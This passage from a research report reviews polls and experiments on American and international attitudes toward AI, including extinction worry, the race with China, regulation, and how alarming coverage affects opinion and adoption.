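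Roser, founder of the online publication Our World in Data, compared five recent surveys that used probability samples and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in all of them. In a Gallup survey from May, 9 percent chose the positive answer, the same share as in Pew's survey. In October, 17 percent told Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad" for society, and 2 percent said "extremely good". The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in June and July about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years, and 39 percent expected it to be negative and 18 percent positive. Quinnipiac University, which telephones people at random and offers no middle answer, found in March that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm.

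Attitudes toward AI have both improved and worsened in these surveys. Gallup (2026) reports that they had improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, most of all among the young. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's 55 percent was 11 points higher than a year earlier. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53 percent. The weeks of headlines about extinction had made no visible difference to how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

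Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, which makes small changes easier to detect. Between the first survey, in February and March, and the second, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, though this could be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. Such a steep rise, without a matching rise in pessimism about AI, is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that the hostility is mostly about wider economic fears.

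Americans are hopeful about some uses of AI. In Annenberg's first survey, 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research and 16 percent expected it to be bad.

### What "concerned" means

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, 73 percent in all. The words "could" and "potentially" set a low bar, so someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", as could someone who puts it at 60 percent.

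In 2023, shortly after a YouGov poll found that nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might be reporting how probable they thought this was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt. Rethink Priorities is a research group close to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. It asked 2,444 people separately how likely extinction was and how much they worried about AI from day to day. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

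More recent polls also give very different figures depending on what they ask. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the week after Amodei's September essay, and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives its main result. In late May and early June, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely and which issues mattered most to them. It reports the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

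| What people said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
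| Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is one of the two issues that matter most | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

People can give these answers without being inconsistent, just as many homeowners worry about fire but don't expect to have one. But the table shows that the 73 percent isn't the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe, which is probably closer to a quarter. More than nine in ten of the voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely still left AI off their list of top issues. They may have thought extinction was distant, or that politicians couldn't prevent it.

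Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose the agents. Most of the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September were about AI agents harming humanity by themselves.

It is hard to say how far fear of extinction has grown, because few pollsters have repeated a question. In 2023 Quinnipiac found that 54 percent thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent that it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The 54 percent can't be compared directly with the later 73 percent, because the earlier question made people choose between a threat and a benefit and the later one didn't. YouGov has used the same wording for longer, though with an opt-in panel. YouGov (2023) found in April that 46 percent were very or somewhat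 concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 a survey with that wording found 36 percent, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports, and YouGov (2025) then found concern rising again. Fear of extinction seems to have fallen and then risen, unlike Pew's more general measure.

### Slower, but not stopped

The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In May, 71 percent had said "too fast" in an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), so results from the two kinds of sample were similar on this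 subject.

People who think AI is moving too fast may still want different remedies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for American AI companies, 47 percent of respondents wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Amodei's request for a slower pace was therefore closer to the typical American's view than President Trump's dismissal of the danger or the campaigners' call for a pause, although presumably few respondents had a 60-day waiting period in mind.

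The AP-NORC survey also asked what the government's priorities should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Smaller majorities said the same of limiting environmental harm and helping the economy grow. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which came last of the six. Respondents could rate all six as very important, so the ranking shows which goals they care about most but not which they would give up for others.

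Many also distrust the politicians and companies that could slow AI down. In the same survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Safety or the lead over China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the size of the majority depends on which answers pollsters count. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent gave it at least a 6, which RAND counted as "crucial", and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes this as a "resounding yes" to the White House's view that AI is a contest America must win. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What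 Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77 percent, so the two surveys probably found much the same opinion.

Neither survey asked what people would give up American leadership for. In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on that choice. Swartz (2026) writes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. More Republicans chose the rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive,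 and most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

People can hold both views without contradiction. Many may also doubt that rules would make America lose its lead. The word "potentially" in the question leaves room for that doubt, and people who have it give up very little by choosing safety. Pollsters don't seem to have asked a harder question, in which the loss is certain and specific, such as Chinese companies having the strongest hacking tools.

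Few Americans think their country is ahead in AI, although the best models are American. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent called them equal and 33 percent weren't sure. Someone who believes China is ahead might see no point in holding back to protect a lead, or might want to hurry and catch up. The forced choice also doesn't distinguish between these two views.

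In a survey in February and March, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Five percent of respondents expected a positive effect, 43 percent expected a negative one and 30 percent weren't sure. Those who answered "negative" could have meant either that the United States would lose or that the rivalry would become more dangerous, so the result doesn't give critics of alarm proof that Americans expect to lose.

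### How wording and sponsors change the answers

Pollsters who make people choose between caution and speed usually get a large majority for caution, but its size depends on how attractive each option sounds:

| Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards, even if that slows development | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
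| Develop AI carefully, to manage the risks | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% (Fox News, December 2025) |
| Go slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that means mistakes | 77% to 23% (Axios Harris, 2025) |
| Regulate AI strictly, because of its potential risks | Regulate it minimally, to promote innovation | 59% to 25% (Rutgers, August 2026) |

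The questions reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) were always likely to produce lopsided results, because hardly anyone will defend carelessness or mistakes. The question in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) is fairer, because "strictly regulated" sounds like a burden and "innovation" sounds like a benefit. It also allowed for people who wanted neither. Its majority for caution is the smallest in the table but still more than two to one. Gallup found in 2025 that 97 percent of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to some rules, a figure so high that it is almost uninformative. When Gallup asked who should write the rules, only 54 percent named the government, and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set.

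Small changes in how a poll describes an issue can affect the results as much as the answer options do. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48 percent expected more good than harm. It also offered more answer options, which may account for part of the difference. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favor of the proposed six-month pause under three different wordings. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favor when its question mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with the open letter.

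Sponsors choose a poll's questions and decide which answers to publicize. The Future of Life Institute, which organized that letter, reported in 2025 that 64 percent of Americans wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Quinnipiac's comparable figure was 30 percent. The main reason for the gap seems to be that Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose livelihoods depend on copyright. In that poll, AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. A company that wanted the opposite headline could get one honestly by asking only whether American leadership is important, as RAND did.

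But sponsorship seems to affect the size of these majorities more than which side they take. Fox News and Quinnipiac don't campaign for AI rules, and their polls found majorities on the same side as the campaign groups' polls did. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes another Fox News poll, in which 77 percent of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation.

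### How the parties changed places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the two parties were level, at 50 and 51 percent. In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The national total was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, so concern must have risen by roughly 10 points among Democrats and fallen by roughly 10 among Republicans.

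Concern that AI will end humanity has grown mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the shares were 61 percent and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Later that month, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

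Opinion of the AI industry has divided by party since Trump's return to office. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats had roughly similar opinions of AI companies, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites the Axios Harris poll. By May 2026, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Democrats are now also less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal described in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People tend to trust regulators more when their own party appoints them. As a result, the voters who most want federal rules now have the least confidence that this administration will write good ones.

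Republican voters still differ from the president on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 54 percent of them said AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 percent of Democrats. Annenberg found that 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 9 percent thought it had done too much, while 80 percent of Democrats thought it had done too little. The parties are about as far apart on the contest with China. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important. The gap between generations was wider, with 56 percent of people over 65 giving that answer and 26 percent of those under 30. The race narrative therefore appeals least to the age group whose worry about AI has grown most.

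### How other countries compare

Americans are more worried about AI than most. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about AI in 2025. In both 2022 and 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people online in 26 countries whether products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The share who thought so rose slightly, from 52 to 55 percent. In 2024, 83 percent of respondents in China agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

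The share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival also jumped by 10 points in 2023. YouGov, which had been asking the question for six years, reported the rise in *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

People can like AI products and still want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in all seven countries agreed that AI needs regulation, and support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

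The two political scientists then ran a conjoint experiment, a method for finding out which features of a policy matter to people without asking them directly. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. Because of this random variation, any difference in how often people chose safety and innovation proposals must come from the aim itself.

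Proposals aimed at safety did better than those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56 percent to 44. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The gap is much smaller than the majorities in the American polls, which suggests that the preference for safety is less overwhelming when nobody describes the alternative as hasty. But the two results can't be compared directly, because people in the experiment were weighing three features at once.

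The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but too weakly to rule out chance. They preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference between the two and people in the other five countries favored international rules. People in the two leading AI powers are therefore the least eager for the kind of international agreement that Amodei and advocates of a pause both want.

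These results partly support the critics of alarm, who fear that less anxious countries will pull ahead, because the Chinese public seems keener on AI and less inclined to put safety before innovation. But the Chinese samples probably overrepresent educated city dwellers, who have more to gain from AI, and some people may hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with a policy their government has adopted. The Chinese public also strongly supports regulation, which suggests that a country can like AI and still want rules for it.

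## Whether alarming language changes opinion or use

Critics of alarm assume that frightening language makes people afraid of AI and that frightened people use it less. Experiments support the first assumption, at least for the few minutes after people read a text. The second has much weaker support. Americans have used AI more even as their opinion of it has worsened, and nobody seems to have published a study of whether alarm changes what people do.

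### What one article can do

The best evidence on the first assumption comes from *framing experiments*, surveys in which randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of an issue, so that differences in their answers must come from the wording. In May 2024, American researchers ran one with about 3,000 people. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a second read an article of similar length on its risks, and a third read only a short definition of AI. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

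The article on risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for areas such as jobs, health care and education by 0.80 points, and their support for developing AI further by 0.67. The article on benefits raised expectations by half as much. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points among those who read about risks, but it didn't fall among those who read about benefits. Bad news therefore had more effect than good news, as Jensen Huang fears.

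The experiment tested only mild alarm, though, because the article on risks dealt largely with everyday matters such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could affect only the two groups given one. Those groups ended up with 829 and 877 people, compared with 1,330 in the third. If all three started at the same size, the results apply more to people who read patiently than to the general public.

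Surveys without an experiment also link fear to support for rules. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that in 2023, Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favor slowing it down or banning some kinds of it. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulating it. People who knew more about AI were also more supportive, which counts against the view that only ignorance makes the public want rules.

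### Talk of extinction

Huang complains mainly about stories of the end of the world, which have a smaller effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

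The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as the AI Now Institute and others say. They found no consistent evidence of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that this result concerns individuals. Talk of extinction could still change what governments fund or which experts they consult without changing what the public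 worries about.

An older experiment came closer to testing the kind of claim that Huang blames for AI's unpopularity. In 2021 James Bingaman and colleagues reported that 58 percent of Americans supported developing AI when they read nothing about it first, compared with 55 percent of those who first read a sentence saying that AI could disrupt lives and even end humanity. A single sentence is a weak test of how such claims affect opinion.

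Campaigners who want the public to worry have reached a similar conclusion about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They measured how far a message might move people to act, so a message that scored poorly might still have frightened someone.

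Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that warnings of catastrophe can persuade people if they come last. The firm held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The argument for safety rules that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. The groups were small, and the firm didn't run a randomized comparison of this order with others.

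These results support Huang's complaint about forecasts of mass job loss better than his complaint about forecasts of extinction.

### Talk of a race

Researchers have done less to find out whether talk of a race with China changes opinion. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried it in a survey they published in 2019, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone first read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read a short news article, which came in three versions:

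- A national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI to serve all of humanity.

The call to stay ahead of China made little difference to what people wanted. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. Hawking's warning about the same war had no clear effect, so Musk's result may be partly due to chance or to the speaker. Even the people who read no article had just heard about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't test how the idea of a race affects someone who hasn't been thinking about it.

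A poll by America's New Majority Project, a group founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, suggests a larger effect. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 points more than before. But the pollsters asked the same people twice within one survey, with no comparison group, and some respondents may have guessed the purpose of the second question.

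In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations without saying who wrote them. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks that America should do everything it can to help its companies win, and 21 percent disagreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment. The Pope's statement is much easier to agree with, so the gap doesn't show that voters prefer caution to winning. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption of state laws.

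The two also ran a proper experiment, in which each voter learned an imaginary candidate's party and one AI policy. Voters liked candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and in the six states the study focused on, they disliked candidates who would limit state AI laws. Neither test varied whether people heard about China. Nobody seems to have published an experiment since 2019 that varies this and measures support for caution.

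Polls that ask people to choose between safety and winning the AI race can't fill this gap, because each answer combines several ideas. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) makes this objection to a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. One question offered a choice between helping workers at some cost to technology companies' profits and helping companies even if they eliminate jobs. Someone who picks the first may care about workers, dislike the companies or oppose the job losses. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to questions written to make caution look unpopular.

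### Why an experiment may not match years of news

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of reading, and such effects can fade quickly. In 2006 political scientists worked with the Texas governor's re-election campaign to run television advertisements at random times and places. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the effect was gone a week later. The effects of written arguments may last longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles changed readers' views and that much of the change remained after a month.

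An experiment also makes people read something they might have skipped, and shows them only one side. Outside an experiment, a person who sees Dario Amodei's warning may see Huang's reply the same evening. Experiments on other political issues have found that opposing messages often cancel each other out.

Other differences could instead make the experiments understate the effect of alarm. A person who hears a hundred warnings over three years might change far more than one who reads a single article. And by 2024, everyone in the comparison groups had already been exposed to a year of headlines about extinction. If those had already frightened people, five more headlines would add little.

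### What else could explain the worry

Experiments can't settle how years of coverage affect opinion, so the timing of changes in opinion is useful additional evidence. Concern in Pew's surveys was already high in 2023 and has barely changed since, so the July attack and the September warnings of 2026 can't have caused it.

The warnings of 2023 might have raised concern about AI. Huang could also argue that concern would have fallen as people got used to AI if repeated alarm hadn't kept it high. Flat figures can't rule this out, but internet searches count somewhat against it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

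Fear for jobs has grown more than most other worries. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. But only 30 percent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In a separate survey early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41 percent of employed people were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. People who worry more about the economy than about their own workplace probably got much of that worry from the news, so fear for jobs may be partly an effect of alarm. It may also come from layoffs that employers blame on AI, or from friends who can't find work.

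Data centers give people a reason to dislike AI that has little to do with what anyone says about it. Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of Americans would oppose one in their community. Of the opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The pollsters offered only these three reasons, so respondents could not answer that they opposed a data center because they feared AI.

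Bad personal experience explains only part of the opposition to AI. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a survey by a public relations firm that sells advice on trust, found that only 18 percent of users who rejected the growing use of AI had had a very bad experience with it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Most people who have tried AI and still dislike its spread are probably judging it by something other than how well it works for them.

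### Worried people who use AI anyway

If fear kept people from using AI, we would expect use to fall, or at least to stall, as opinion worsened. Quinnipiac asked about both in April 2025 and again in March 2026:

| What Americans said | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| They have used AI to analyze data | 17% | 27% |
| They have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
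| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |

Pew found that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, though the question changed slightly. Adults under 50 were twice as likely to use it as older adults. Yet adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48 percent expecting AI to be bad for society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over.

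People often use things they disapprove of. RAND points out that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores early in 2025. In a survey that spring, 72 percent of Americans rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

Rising use doesn't prove that fear has no effect, because use might have risen faster without it. Some use is also involuntary. An employee whose company puts a chatbot into every program counts as a user whatever she thinks of it. Edelman found that more than two-thirds of Americans who distrust AI feel it is being forced on them.

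The closest thing to a test of the second assumption is an experiment on AI and the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about how much energy AI consumes, and others one about how AI can save energy. The negative text lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but had no clear effect on whether they would pay for a chatbot or choose a thermostat, refrigerator or washing machine with AI in it. The positive text made people more willing to pay for all of these products but, oddly, did not increase their general intention to use AI.

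The economists conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The finding on optimism is good news for Huang, since it suggests that companies could win customers by explaining what AI is good for, even if the warnings continue. The claim about pessimism is too strong, given the drop in intended use. But it is easy to say you will use a product less, and nobody checked whether the participants did. Energy use is also a very different worry from extinction.

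The experiments used scales of different lengths, so the table below gives each effect as a share of the whole scale:

| What people read | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| An article on AI's risks | Support for developing AI fell | 11% |
| An article on AI's risks | Support for federal regulation rose | 3.5% |
| Headlines on catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | Belief that AI could cause one rose | 6–7% |
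| A text on AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Intention to use AI fell | 5% |
| A text on AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Support for environmental rules on AI companies rose | 3% |

Support for rules changed less than people's other views in both experiments that measured it. One reason may be that most people already wanted rules.

People who fear AI can also support their country's use of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful, which is also a reason to want their own military to have it.

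### What keeps people and companies from using AI

Distrust keeps some people from using AI. In Edelman's survey, 70 percent of Americans who use AI less than once a month gave a reason related to trust, compared with 43 percent in China. This partly supports Huang, but Edelman's trust category includes worry about how companies use and protect personal data, and Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Executives who want these people to use AI would do better to protect their data than to ask researchers to stop talking about extinction.

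Companies seem to hold back from using AI mostly for reasons other than alarm about its risks. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in the fall of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. Economists at the bureau found that businesses not using AI most often said it didn't apply to them. In Europe, companies that had considered AI and decided against it have most often told Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that they lacked the expertise. Legal uncertainty and data protection also rank high, as they do among the German companies that blame the GDPR. These surveys don't appear to offer fear of catastrophe as an answer, so they can't rule it out as a reason.

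An article from the Lowy Institute argues that talk of AI risk in the West makes restrictions seem legitimate, and that institutions hesitate when they can't predict the rules. Alarm might therefore affect companies without frightening anyone who works there. For example, a hospital director who doesn't fear AI might still wait to buy it until legislators have decided on the rules. This is more plausible than warnings of extinction scaring her off, but the obstacle is then legal uncertainty rather than fear.

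### Why the Chinese are keener on AI

People who fear that alarm is costing America its lead often cite Edelman's comparison of five countries. The firm surveyed about 1,000 people online in each in October 2025:

| Country | Embrace growing use of AI | Reject it | Employees who use AI at least weekly in their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54% | 10% | 60% |
| Brazil | 35% | 24% | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 18% | 46% | 37% |
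| United States | 17% | 49% | 37% |
| Germany | 16% | 42% | 38% |

People use AI more at work in countries where they like it more, but the figures are equally consistent with use making people like it. In all four countries where Edelman made the comparison, people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas trusted it at least 36 points more than people who said it had made no difference. If AI spreads through Chinese offices because of government pressure, for example, workers there could come to like it because they use it. Brazilians are much less enthusiastic about AI than the Chinese but use it as much at work, so enthusiasm alone can't explain how much people use it.

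Something else could also cause both. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) links Chinese enthusiasm to AI's place in daily life from childhood. Many Chinese adults have also seen new technology arrive as incomes rose rapidly, while 65 percent of the poorest quarter of Americans told Edelman that generative AI would leave people like them behind. The Chinese figure may also be too high. Lawfare warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because the state promotes the technology as a national priority and people lack free access to information about it.

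The difference isn't limited to China and America. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reports an earlier Edelman survey in which people in nine rich countries, including France, Sweden and Australia, rejected the growing use of AI by three to one. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and Thailand, far more people accepted it than rejected it. American executives' warnings reach Kenya and India, where many people read the news in English, as well as Sweden.

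The gap in trust between China and the United States is also older than most of the alarm. In February 2023, before the open letter and the statement on extinction, 72 percent of people in China and 32 percent in the United States trusted AI, according to Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023). In October 2025, Edelman found 87 percent in China and 32 percent in the United States. If the two surveys are comparable, the gap grew because trust rose in China, while American trust was the same in both surveys.

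### What would support Huang's claim

To show that Huang is right, a study would have to find that people or companies who heard more alarm later used AI less than similar ones who heard less. The difference would have to last for months and be large enough to matter to a national economy. A researcher could randomly choose some participants to receive alarming news regularly for half a year and, with everyone's permission, track how much they used AI. AI companies know how many people use their products each day, so they could more quickly check whether use dipped after the headlines of September 2026. Neither Huang nor the companies seem to have published such an analysis.

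His example of students put off software engineering by gloomy forecasts is easier to check, and there is some evidence for it. In the fall of 2025, about six in ten university computing departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey said their undergraduate enrollment had fallen. But graduates were also having trouble finding programming jobs, and some students had moved to new degrees in AI. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know whether students who had heard the gloomiest forecasts about AI before choosing a degree were more likely to choose another subject.

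## How policymakers' views have changed

Alarm could also harm competitiveness by frightening legislators into passing broad rules. Officials' views on AI have shifted several times since 2022, and not always as this argument predicts. Local officials became more supportive of regulation after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 several governments backed away from regulation in the hope of growth, and in 2026 AI's new hacking abilities revived interest in it. By December 2026 Congress had before it three proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

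### What local officials told researchers

The clearest evidence of a change comes from local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials for researchers, drew both samples at random from places with more than 1,000 residents.

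| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. With nearly 300 Republicans in each sample, a 25-point rise is far too large to be due to chance. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 percent.

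The researchers questioned a new sample each year, so they can't say how many individuals changed their minds. They also can't say why opinion moved. The second survey, in May and June 2023, came after ChatGPT's release and the open letter asking for a pause, and some officials answered it after the statement on extinction.

Many of these officials' worries were about ordinary matters, though a critic of alarm could reasonably say that they had taken fright. Across both years, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation, although 56 percent thought it would make a war between great powers more likely. The policies the officials liked best were stricter data privacy rules and retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation. Sixty-two percent expected AI to speed up American innovation, so many of those who wanted rules must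 also have expected the technology to do some good.

Local officials risk little by supporting regulation, because few of them have to vote on it. Fifty-seven percent thought their government was unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent did not feel informed enough to make one.

### Where state legislators split

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators, who write AI laws, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators and received answers from 129 in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to reply. The survey ran only once, so it can't show a trend. To find out how AI becomes a partisan issue, the researchers also studied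 the debates over four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

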